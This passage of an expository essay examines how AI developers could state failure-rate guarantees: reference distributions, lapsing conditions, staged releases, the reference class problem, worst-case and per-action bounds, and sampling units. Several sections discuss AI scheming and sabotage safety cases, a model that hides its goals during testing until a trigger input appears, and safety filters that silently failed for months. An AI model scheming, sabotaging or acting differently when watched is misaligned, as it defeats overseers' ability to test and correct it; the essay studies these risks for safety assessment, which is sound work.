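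The lack of public exposure data would be the easiest gap to close. Waymo publishes its mileage for each small area of a city, although no law requires it to. If an AI developer disclosed 50 serious failures without disclosing how many conversations its model had and of what kinds, outsiders could not calculate a failure rate, just as IIHS could not calculate incident rates for Cruise and Zoox.

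## Guarantees over uses that do not exist yet

A developer decides whether to release a model before the public has used it, but the failures that matter for that decision happen after release. Existing logs record what people asked an older model with older tools, so a guarantee that supports a release arguably has to cover later uses too. New uses can also begin without any action by the developer. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) acknowledges that API customers can connect its models to whatever powerful tools they like and won't always tell Anthropic what those tools can do.

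Future usage can differ from past usage in three ways. The first is that known uses can become more or less common. This is the easiest change to handle because a limit that holds for every kind of use also holds for any mixture of them, as with the narrow guarantees for groups of users. A later section covers gradual changes of this sort.

New tools or customers can also create new kinds of use. The developer can test the ones it anticipates before release, but has to guess how users will word their prompts and how often each use will occur.

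Finally, a model's new abilities can make new uses possible. People soon stop asking for things a model can't do. If an assistant has always failed at negotiations with suppliers that last several weeks, its logs will contain few requests for them, and most of those attempts will end early. Once a new model can do the job, people will ask for it more often. The developer may not know about the ability at release.

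### Scenarios generated from a taxonomy

A developer can test future uses by inventing them systematically. It lists kinds of user, tools and permissions, and a program combines them. Twenty kinds of user, fifteen tools and four levels of permission give 1,200 combinations. One might be a school secretary whose assistant can send email without asking first. A language model can write tasks for each combination, and testers can run the tasks with simulated tools, as OpenAI did for Codex.

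This method can cover a tool that the developer plans to launch next month. But a taxonomy lists kinds of use without showing how often each occurs. If the developer treats all 1,200 combinations as equally common, the resulting failure probability describes the generator, as the BEAVER certificates did. The developer could avoid estimating frequencies by bounding the failure rate of each combination separately. To show with 95% confidence that none of the 1,200 fails more than 1% of the time, it would need 1,004 failure-free runs of each, or about 1.2 million runs. If the assistant can use any two tools together, there are 8,400 combinations, and the developer would need about 10 million runs.

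A taxonomy also contains only what its authors thought of. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows how much a second group can add. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and an awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, looking for other routes to severe harm.

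The reviewers found precedents for severe harm that required no stealth. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. The reviewers concluded that one accepted change can cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. Part of the disagreement may be about scope, since they could not tell whether DeepMind meant to cover mistakes. Still, testers who derived their scenarios from DeepMind's two conditions would probably have left out this kind of accident.

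Comparing independently written lists can give a rough estimate of how many scenarios are missing. Suppose one team lists 40 scenarios, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios. If it also found two-thirds of all scenarios, there are 60 in total, and 10 are on neither list. But teams with similar training tend to overlook the same scenarios, which makes this estimate too low.

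Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 examines eight ways in which its model Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe by tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. The report does not claim that this list is complete. It argues that the eight, together with unlisted ones that have similar causes and that similar safeguards would stop, make up the vast majority of the relevant risk. This is a sensible way to extend the list, but it covers only unforeseen cases that resemble the listed ones.

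### The worst case over a set of distributions

A developer that can't predict the future distribution can describe a set of possible distributions and bound the failure probability under the worst of them. If S is the set, the quantity to bound is

max over P in S of Σ P(x) · f(x)

In the billing example, a cautious tester used the same idea by taking the worst result over a range of customers' wordings. The guarantee holds as long as the real distribution is in the set, so nobody has to say which one is most likely.

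Suppose an assistant's existing uses fail at most 0.1% of the time, and the assistant is about to gain access to users' email. The developer expects email tasks to make up between 0% and 10% of traffic and to fail between 0.01% and 2% of the time. If λ is the share of email tasks and g is their failure rate, the overall failure probability is at most

(1 − λ) · 0.1% + λ · g = 0.1% + λ · (g − 0.1%)

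This is largest when both λ and g are at the top of their ranges, which gives 0.1% + 10% × 1.9% = 0.29%. The lower ends of the ranges have no effect on the bound. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Bound on overall failure probability |
|---|---|
| As above | 0.29% |
| Existing uses fail at most 0.01% of the time | 0.209% |
| Email is at most 5% of traffic | 0.195% |
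| Email tasks fail at most 0.5% of the time | 0.14% |
| Email tasks might always fail | 10.09% |

The overall bound depends mostly on the range for the email failure rate. Even if the existing uses never failed, the bound would be 0.2%. The developer would need about 30,000 failure-free tests to lower the limit for existing uses to 0.01%, and the overall bound would still be above 0.2%. About 600 failure-free email tasks would support the 0.5% limit for email and halve the overall bound. If the developer has no evidence about email tasks, it can't rule out a failure rate of 100%, and the overall bound rises above 10%.

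The 2% therefore needs evidence of its own. At 95% confidence, 149 independent email tasks without a failure would be enough, but those tasks would have to resemble the ones users will set, so the developer again has to choose a distribution, now for email alone. This is easier because the developer can study how people already handle their email. If the 0.1% and the 2% each come from a test at 95% confidence, the overall bound is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

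The bound becomes less useful as the set of distributions grows. It rises to 1.05% with five new tools that each have the same ranges as email. If the set contains every possible distribution, the bound is the failure rate on the worst kind of request, which is close to 100% for any model that some prompt can reliably break. A narrow set gives a lower bound on paper but may leave out the distribution that actually occurs, and the calculation would not show the omission.

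Developers can enforce some limits instead of predicting them. A company that gives email access to only a small group of users can keep email below 10% of traffic, however popular the feature turns out to be.

### A measure over every computable environment

Somebody still has to imagine what belongs in a set of distributions. Theorists have proposed a measure that avoids this by including every situation a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter introduced it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) as a definition of machine intelligence. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's intelligence is its expected reward, summed over all computable environments with more weight on simpler ones:

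Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

V(π, μ), which is at most 1, is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They give simpler environments more weight because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

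Legg and Hutter weighted environments to measure intelligence, not to certify products, but replacing the reward in their measure with the chance of failure would make those weights a reference distribution. Every computable environment has some weight, so the guarantee would cover any future use that a computer could simulate.

The difficulty is that this measure would give almost no weight to the things people do with an assistant. If the shortest description of an email task and its mailbox took 1,000 bits, the model could fail at the task every time without noticeably changing the overall failure probability. In general, if the overall failure probability is at most p, this implies only that the failure rate in an environment whose shortest description is K bits is at most p · 2^K. Even for a toy environment of 20 bits, a developer who wanted to guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.1%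 would have to show an overall failure probability of at most about one in a billion.

The result also depends on the reference machine. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine imitate the other. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines, but even ten bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Suppose the only two environments are a quiz and an email task. On one machine the quiz takes 5 bits to describe and the email task 15, and on another the lengths are reversed. A model that fails 1% of quizzes and half of email tasks would have a failure probability of about 1% on the first machine and 50% on the second.

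A developer could choose a machine on which common human tasks have short programs, but would then need to know which tasks are common, which is the information an operational profile contains. Also, no program can compute K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the original measure as a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

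### Guarantees that lapse

A developer can also say in advance when its guarantee will stop applying, as in the billing example, where the claim covered one version of the service until a review date. For the email assistant, the developer might claim a failure probability of at most 0.29% for as long as email makes up no more than 10% of traffic, the model stays the same and nobody connects another tool. If any of these conditions fails, the claim lapses until the developer has tested again. The developer has to reassess when the assistant gains a new ability, but doesn't have to predict how people will use it.

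Anthropic's risk reports have conditions of this kind, although they give no failure probability. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It warns that the argument "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models", because small differences in training can change a model's behaviour. It then lists thirteen claims on which the conclusion depends, with examples of what would undermine each. Four of them are:

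| Claim | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely deployed model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, except after a very small update |
| Progress is gradual | A model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor |
| Many forms of monitoring cover the model | Use in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does |
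| No major government relies heavily on Claude for high-stakes decisions | Credible evidence that a government where Claude is deployed relies on any language model in this way |

Such limits have already excluded new models. Anthropic judged that its 2025 pilot report, written mainly about Claude Opus 4, also covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examines a broader Anthropic risk report from February 2026 in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It points out that this report covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the report does not apply to the later Claude Mythos Preview.

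Most of the thirteen claims concern the model or Anthropic's tests or security, and only about three concern how people use the model. The pilot report had one more claim about use. That report would have come into doubt if Anthropic learned that another major AI developer was using Claude at scale and couldn't reduce the resulting risk. In the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic expects some other leading developers to use the model and drops this condition, though it still analyses the danger.

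To cover future models, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level of ability, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next scheduled tests will stay under the dangerous level. This works only if abilities grow slowly enough between tests. The reviewers doubt that DeepMind can take this for granted, because some of the abilities that would make scheming possible also make products more useful, and developers are working to improve them. They recommend specifying in the safety case what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

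The reviewers also could not tell how widely DeepMind intended the model to be used. Its safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

### Releasing in stages

When a guarantee lapses because of a new tool, the developer has no bound when it knows least about how people will use that tool. Releasing the tool in stages limits the harm while the developer collects evidence. In the email example, the developer could first limit email tasks to 1% of traffic. Even if these tasks failed 2% of the time, the overall failure probability would be at most 0.119%. After about 600 independent email tasks without a failure, the developer could raise the share to 10% and claim an overall bound of 0.14%.

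Results from early users carry over to later users only if both groups use email in much the same way. They may not, because people who volunteer for a trial may be more skilled than average, and attackers may wait until a feature is widely available. The developer should also fix the number of tasks for each stage in advance. If it keeps checking the results and expands access as soon as they look good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds without a correction.

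In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) writes that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came only after the release, so it could not have supported the decision to release Opus 4.6, though it could support a wider rollout or the release of a similar model. It is also weaker evidence about subtle sabotage than about obvious accidents, since people may take months to notice sabotage.

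A developer can also delay a particular use. In late November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future models. If staff use and check the model during those 14 days, they should find its common failures before it can affect its successors, but that may be too short a time to reveal rare ones.

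### Noticing that a condition has failed

A conditional guarantee protects people only if someone notices when a condition fails. Anthropic's example about governments begins "We gain credible evidence", so the report would come into question when Anthropic learns of such use, which could be long after the use began. Anthropic acknowledges that it can monitor its models far less closely at other organisations than inside the company.

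Conditions can fail unnoticed inside the company too. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters failed to run on platforms used by outside contractors. About 50,000 contractors had access, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of alerts, so there were no alert records that might have revealed the problem.

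When Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low" in February 2026, the filters had been off on these platforms for about nine months. Anthropic later had a model check all the exchanges, and people reviewed the flagged ones, except those from its own staff or red-team exercises. They found no clearly worrying misuse. Anthropic has since raised its rating to "low but not negligible", and says that discovering the filters were off makes other unknown problems of this kind more likely.

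Automatic checks would catch some failures sooner. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends linking each claim to performance measures with alert thresholds, and recording which system version each piece of evidence applies to. For the email assistant, a counter could warn the developer when email approaches 10% of traffic. Someone would also have to test the counter, for instance by sending artificial email tasks to confirm that it records them.

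A fixed expiry date limits how long an unnoticed change can matter, but the period has to be short compared with the time between releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, describes the situation up to 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that Claude Opus 5 was released between those dates.

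## The case that no distribution can be specified in advance

A guarantee with an expiry date still requires predicting which uses will occur before that date and roughly how often. Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that anyone can predict this for an open-ended system, or that such a prediction would be enough.

### One question in many classes

Any single event belongs to many classes, the outcome of interest has a different frequency in each, and nothing about the event determines which class is the right one. The logician John Venn raised this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem.

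Suppose a 70-year-old woman who takes a blood thinner asks an assistant, in Portuguese, whether she can also take ibuprofen. She wants to know how likely the answer is to be wrong. The developer has graded a sample of past answers and found errors in 0.2% of those about medicines, 1% of those in Portuguese and 3% of those about combining drugs. Her question falls into all three categories.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable data. This rules out the 0.2% figure, because questions about combining drugs are a subset of questions about medicines. It doesn't decide between 1% and 3%, because neither of the remaining classes contains the other. The developer could look at Portuguese questions about combining drugs. But if the sample contains only four of these, all answered correctly, the clean-run formula gives a 95% upper bound of 53%. Narrowing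 the class further by the woman's age and her blood thinner may leave no earlier questions.

Treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that the real difficulty is working out which objective facts should constrain the belief, which includes choosing the class.

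In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) suggests that all probabilities may be conditional, which would help defenders of guarantees. The probability that an answer is wrong would then be defined only relative to a particular class of questions. Nobody would have to discover the right class, but anyone who states a probability would have to state the class with it. A guarantee with a named reference distribution already meets this requirement. However, somebody still has to choose and defend the class, and a developer has an obvious reason to prefer the class that gives the 0.2%.

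Data can also settle more than the woman's case suggests. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) consider two statistical models that fit the known data equally well but often disagree about individual cases. Each might, for example, predict the chance that an AI model's answer is wrong. The cases where they clearly disagree fall into two groups, those where the first model's prediction is higher and those where it is lower. In the larger group, the two average predictions differ, so the actual error rate must differ from at least one of them. Correcting that model makes it more accurate, and repeating the procedure brings the two models' predictions together.

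Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 cases would bring the predictions of two fairly accurate models within five percentage points of each other on 95% of cases. A guarantee of one failure in 1,000 requires much closer agreement. Their formula, which leaves out constant factors, gives about 3 billion cases for agreement within 0.1 percentage points on 99.9% of cases, even if both models start with a mean squared error of only 0.001. The method also assumes that every case comes from one fixed distribution. In the notation of the first section, it can improve estimates of f(x) but can't determine which P(x) to use.

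### Context that the prompt leaves out

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether a model is safe without first specifying where and how people will use it. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures the reader to a harmful web page. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to click. The criminal never shows the model the page behind the link, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

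This is a problem for any guarantee based on prompts. If c is the context of a request, the chance that a request of kind x leads to harm is an average over contexts:

f(x) = Σ P(c | x) · f(x, c)

Logs record the request x but usually not its context c. Suppose that one in 1,000 identical requests for a deadline email comes from a criminal. A grader who sees only the transcripts has to mark all of them as failures or none of them, which gives a failure rate of 100% or 0% instead of 0.1%. A larger sample of logs would not correct this.

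Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses. They think any model can be misused, so they would use red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers can do with AI.

The argument is strongest for misuse, its stated subject. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude people's reliance on bad medical or legal advice from its scope and agree that studying models makes sense in those cases. A grader can usually check a medical answer without knowing why someone asked. But context can matter for honest users too. If the woman forgets to mention her blood thinner, her question looks the same as thousands of others for which "yes" is a reasonable answer.

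Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in every context, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse these is important. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket rules against either are unhelpful. The demand to specify a context first resembles Zhao's case for narrow guarantees. This demand is a reason against stating a single failure probability for a general-purpose model, but not against stating one for a billing service whose users and tools the company knows.

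### Safety on every input

Researchers who worry about catastrophes object to the averaging itself. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with separating the problem of judging whether a system's outputs are good from the problem of making sure it never causes a catastrophe. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls a setting low-stakes if no single action can be catastrophic, which makes good average performance a sensible goal. In a high-stakes setting, developers have to prevent the worst failures, however unusual the input.

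*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people have several reasons for assuming the worst and often confuse them. Two that apply here have different consequences for guarantees. The first is scale. If an agent carries out a million tasks a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within a year is about 31%. Scale is a reason to demand a much lower failure probability, but that probability could still be defined over a distribution of uses.

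Another reason no distribution can be specified in advance is that a system might choose when to misbehave. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a model that hides its goals during testing and waits for a particular input. The input might be the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet but somebody probably will. Testers don't know the solution, and no feasible sample of randomly generated text is likely to contain it. The measured failure rate would almost certainly be zero, however much damage the model did once the solution appeared. A statistical guarantee would therefore fail even if the testers had described ordinary use perfectly.

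In 2018 Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Bad advice about ibuprofen would normally be a benign failure. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out benign failures on every input, and hoped to rule out only malign ones. He called his hope of drawing a sharp line between the two highly speculative.

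Searching for bad inputs can't establish that none exist. Christiano gives the example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find, so that a year of searching would reveal 24 failures and ten years only 28. A proof could cover every input, but it would need an exact definition of the behaviour to be ruled out, and nobody has one for "large-scale harm". Proofs also become extremely hard as networks grow, and there are no useful ones for the open-ended behaviour of large language models. BEAVER's guaranteed bounds, for example, applied to one prompt at a time and to replies of at most 16 tokens. Requiring a guarantee for every input would also exclude any model that even one prompt can cause to fail.

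The Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without needing to find an input that causes one. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40, which is too small to measure by sampling. If they always occur together, the probability is 1%. ARC gives a small example of wrongly assuming independence, in which a network computes the same quantity twice and checks whether the results match. They always do, but a method that treats them as independent estimates a 50% chance of a match.

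ARC reported that its methods had not yet outperformed importance sampling, which samples more heavily where failures are likely. It still defines the probability of a catastrophe over a distribution of inputs, and warns that the estimate may be a poor guide to real use if that distribution is wrong. ARC responds to the puzzle example by arguing that evaluators should understand future inputs as well as the model does. This would require a more demanding reference distribution than any developer has today.

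### Bounding the harm of each action

A system can instead check every action just before taking it. The "guaranteed safe AI" programme, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes this possible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes three components of the programme: a world model that predicts the results of actions, a specification of unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or a whole strategy could violate the specification.

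A limit that holds in every context also holds for any mixture of contexts, so nobody has to choose a distribution of uses. The same reasoning applies to the narrow guarantees for groups of users.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the true chance of harm in a given context. Bengio and colleagues start with a collection of theories about the world. Each has a posterior probability, meaning its probability after taking the data into account, and each predicts a chance of harm from the proposed action. The researchers multiply these two numbers for each theory and use the prediction of the theory with the largest product. In an invented example, the assistant is about to tell the woman that ibuprofen is safe for her:

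| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drugs rarely interact | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| They often interact in older people | 9% | 30% | 0.027 |
| They nearly always interact | 1% | 90% | 0.009 |

The middle theory has the largest product, so the bound is 30%. A plain average over the theories would give about 3.7%. A guardrail that blocks any answer with more than a 5% chance of harm would block this answer under the cautious rule but allow it under the average.

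The proof takes two steps. Let w(t) be the posterior probability of theory t and h(t) its predicted chance of harm. If t′ is the theory with the largest product and t* is the true theory, then

w(t′) · h(t′) ≥ w(t*) · h(t*)

Once the data have made the true theory the most probable, w(t*) is at least as large as w(t′), so h(t′) is at least as large as h(t*). The cautious prediction is then an upper bound on the true chance of harm. In the table, the bound would be too low if the third theory were true, because the data have not yet made that theory the most probable.

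This result assumes that the true theory is in the collection, with a prior probability above zero, and that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Bengio and colleagues also derive bounds for data that are not independent. With enough data, the true theory will almost surely become the most probable one and remain so, but the basic theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough. The researchers leave for future work the question of how to collect the data about harm.

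The frequencies of different contexts matter again here. Suppose two theories make the same predictions except about one combination of drugs, which appears in one observation in a million. After 100,000 observations, there is a 90% chance that the data contain no such case. In that case, the data would not change the relative odds of the two theories. The bound itself does not average over uses, but there is little evidence behind it for contexts that are rare in the data. A developer could deliberately collect rare cases, but it would have to know which ones mattered, and people who build curated suites face the same problem.

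The choice of threshold also depends on usage. If the limit on the probability of harm is one in a million per action, a service that takes a million actions a day could still cause one harm a day on average. A stricter limit blocks more requests, and the share of users who get no answer depends on what they ask.

### Safety relative to a posterior

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply similar ideas to the danger that a system has hidden goals. They propose a predictor that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true. They call it disinterested because its training never rewards it for the effects of its predictions. The training data also separate facts from claims. For example, a sentence from a website would normally enter as "this site claimed that the drugs are safe together", so that the predictor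 learns to explain the claim without accepting it as true.

A guardrail uses the predictor to compare the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even with this guardrail. The randomness comes from the training process, not from a random draw of uses. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries. The researchers argue that such predictors are rare among the predictors that training could produce and that nothing in training favours them. The argument depends on these assumptions. The researchers have also specified what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve, but they have not given an algorithm for it.

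The theorem measures harm using the posterior that an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data, which may differ from the truth. If the data contain no sign that two drugs interact, this posterior may assign little risk to an answer that injures the woman. Bengio and colleagues exclude both such honest mistakes and deliberate misuse from their claim. Their guarantee therefore covers something close to Christiano's malign failures and does not limit the error rate of ordinary medical answers.

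The theorem uses the same posterior for the course of deployment, which includes what people will ask, so the distribution over uses is now part of the world model. This has some advantages over a fixed list of uses. New data can update the posterior, and evaluators could test it by comparing the predictor's forecast of next month's requests with the logs. But if the posterior is wrong about how people will use the system, the guarantee can be wrong in the same way as one based on an outdated log.

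### Deciding on a release

A developer who rejects every proposed distribution still has to decide whether to release a model. Suppose its current model gives wrong answers to 0.1% of questions about medicines and 2% of questions about programming, and a replacement gives wrong answers to 0.5% and 1%, respectively. Neither model is better at both. If each model fails on some prompt, a worst-case comparison doesn't show which is better either.

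If all errors count equally, the current model makes fewer of them as long as programming accounts for less than about 29% of these questions. To choose between the models, the developer needs only good evidence about whether the share will be above or below 29%, not the exact distribution. If it could easily be either, the two models' overall error rates will probably be similar, and the developer can decide on other grounds.

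Safety cases still require such judgements. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how developers can break a system into parts, argue that each part has an acceptably low probability of causing an unacceptable outcome, and then examine how the parts interact. They can also assign a probability to each claim and combine these into an overall estimate of risk. Some claims may hold whatever users do, such as a claim that a model cannot carry out a certain attack. But if a claim depends on users rarely making a certain kind of request, estimating its probability requires a forecast of usage, which the developer should state so that others can check it.

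## What to count: prompts, conversations or agent episodes

Forecasting how people will use a system also requires deciding what counts as one use. It could be a single prompt, a turn (one message and its reply within a conversation), a whole conversation, an agent episode (one run on a task, from instruction to stop), everything one person does in a month, or an hour of operation. The choice of this sampling unit is part of the reference distribution. A guarantee of at most one failure in 1,000 uses is much weaker if a use is a single step than if it is a whole task.

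### From steps to episodes

Suppose that an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing at each step, and that one failure spoils the episode. As with the series of tasks in the first section, an episode of k independent steps, each with failure probability p, fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that fails only one step in 10,000 would still fail about 2% of 200-step tasks (1 − 0.9999^200), assuming that steps fail independently and that any failed step fails the task.

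Steps in real episodes are rarely independent. If the average failure rate p over all the steps that agents actually take is 0.01%, and every episode has 200 steps, the share of failed episodes can't exceed 200 × 0.01%, or 2%. Independent failures would give 1.98%, which is close to that maximum. The share is lower when failures cluster in the same episodes. If the agent fails at every step of one episode in 10,000 and never fails in the others, p is still 0.01%, but only 0.01% of episodes fail.

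The true share of episodes that fail can exceed 2% if testers measured p on easier steps than those in real episodes. They might start each test from a clean state, while a working agent has to deal with its earlier mistakes and a long history. If its failure rate per step is 0.01% in the first 100 steps and 0.1% in the next 100, about 10% of episodes fail.

Testers can avoid assuming that turns are independent by using the worst case at every turn, but the guarantee then weakens quickly as the conversation gets longer. If each reply is safe with a probability of at least 99% whatever came before, the guarantee for a 50-turn conversation is only 61%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this by sorting the states of a conversation into groups. It bounds the chance of staying safe within each group and when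 moving between groups, then takes the worst possible path. In experiments, six models were safer than the certified bounds guaranteed. This is consistent with the bounds being valid, but it could also mean that they are loose.

Some harms require several successes in a row. To steal data, an agent might have to find a password, log in and send out the files. If each step has a 1% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded, the chance of completing all three in one attempt is one in a million. But the agent may try again, so testers need to know how many attempts it gets. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a two-step task in which the first step always succeeds, the second succeeds with probability q, and each failure sends the agent back to the start. With a budget of 200 steps, the agent gets 100 attempts. If q is 1 in 10,000, its chance of completing the task is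 about 1%, half of what a tester would calculate by counting every step as an attempt.

Whether one mistake should count as a failed episode depends on whether the agent can undo it. *TRACER* (2026), which measures uncertainty in conversations where a user and an agent work on a task together, defines a breakdown as trouble at any step. If steps were averaged instead, a 200-step conversation with one disastrous step would score 99.5%. TRACER's strict definition makes sense for a deleted database or a mistaken payment. For a coding agent that writes a bug, runs the tests and fixes it, the final state of the code is a better measure.

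The compounding formula is exact when a user asks for k fresh answers to the same prompt, because the model samples them independently. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of ten will be. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that evaluators miss this risk if they check only the output a model gives when it always picks the most probable next token.

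### One month of use in three units

The invented record below covers one month of conversations with an assistant. Each light user has one conversation of two turns, and each heavy user has 21 conversations of 20 turns each. No user has more than one failure.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Conversations | 900 | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| Turns | 1,800 | 42,000 | 43,800 |
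| Failures | 18 | 12 | 30 |

These 30 failures amount to 0.07% of turns, 1% of conversations and 3% of users. Readers can estimate the total number of failures from any of these rates if the developer also publishes the number of turns, conversations or users. But the choice of unit can determine whether an assistant meets a regulator's limit. This assistant would meet a limit of 0.5% if the regulator counted turns, but not if it counted conversations.

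The unit also determines whose experience counts most. Heavy users make up 10% of users but account for 70% of conversations and 96% of turns, so a random sample of turns would come almost entirely from them. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation draws single turns, so it gives more weight to long conversations in the same way. Drawing users at random gives light and heavy users equal weight. If an auditor picks a random user and then one of that user's conversations, the chance of finding a failure is 1.9%, nearly twice the rate for conversations drawn directly, because light users' conversations fail more often (2%, compared with 0.6%).

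A developer that has sampled turns can make every conversation count equally by dividing each turn's weight by the number of turns in its conversation. But if the developer graded only one turn from each conversation, it still won't know how many conversations contained a failure in a turn it didn't grade.

### What a cluster of turns is worth

Grading every turn of a conversation produces many results for little extra effort, but those results are not independent. Let m be the number of turns in each conversation and ρ the correlation between the results of any two turns in the same conversation. If σ² is the variance of a single result, the variance of the average over n turns is

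(σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the variance would be σ²/n. The extra term arises because each turn tends to vary with the m − 1 others in its conversation. Statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. For 2,000 turns in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the variance is the same as for about 417 independent turns. Kaur's estimate that 520 templated prompts were equivalent to about 150 independent ones follows from the same formula.

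Making the conversations longer adds little. If the testers extended the same 100 conversations to 200 turns each, they would have 20,000 turns, but these would be worth only about 490 independent turns, and extending them further could never raise that figure above 500. Collecting 1,000 conversations of 20 turns would also give 20,000 turns, worth about 4,170 independent turns.

Testers can't estimate ρ from a run without failures, because every result is the same. They can instead count each conversation as one draw. If 100 independent conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the share of conversations with a failure is about 3%. If all conversations have the same length, the failure rate per turn can't exceed this share, so 3% is also a valid bound per turn, whatever the correlation. This is about 20 times the 0.15% that testers would claim if they treated all 2,000 turns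 as independent.

When a test does produce failures, testers can estimate the correlation from its results. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences, to language model tests. A standard error measures how much an average would vary from one sample to the next. Miller takes each pair of results from the same group, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, and adds these products to the usual calculation. With this method, testers don't have to assume a value for ρ or that the groups are the same size.

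Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. The last column below follows from squaring the ratio between the two:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |

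DROP has many questions about each passage of text, while MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. RACE-H has fewer than half as many questions as DROP, but its effective sample size is almost three times as large. None of these benchmarks consists of conversations, so developers would have to measure the correlation in their own traffic. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, researchers still largely report evaluation results without error bars. Miller's method can't produce a bound from a run with no failures, because every deviation is zero, which makes the standard error zero.

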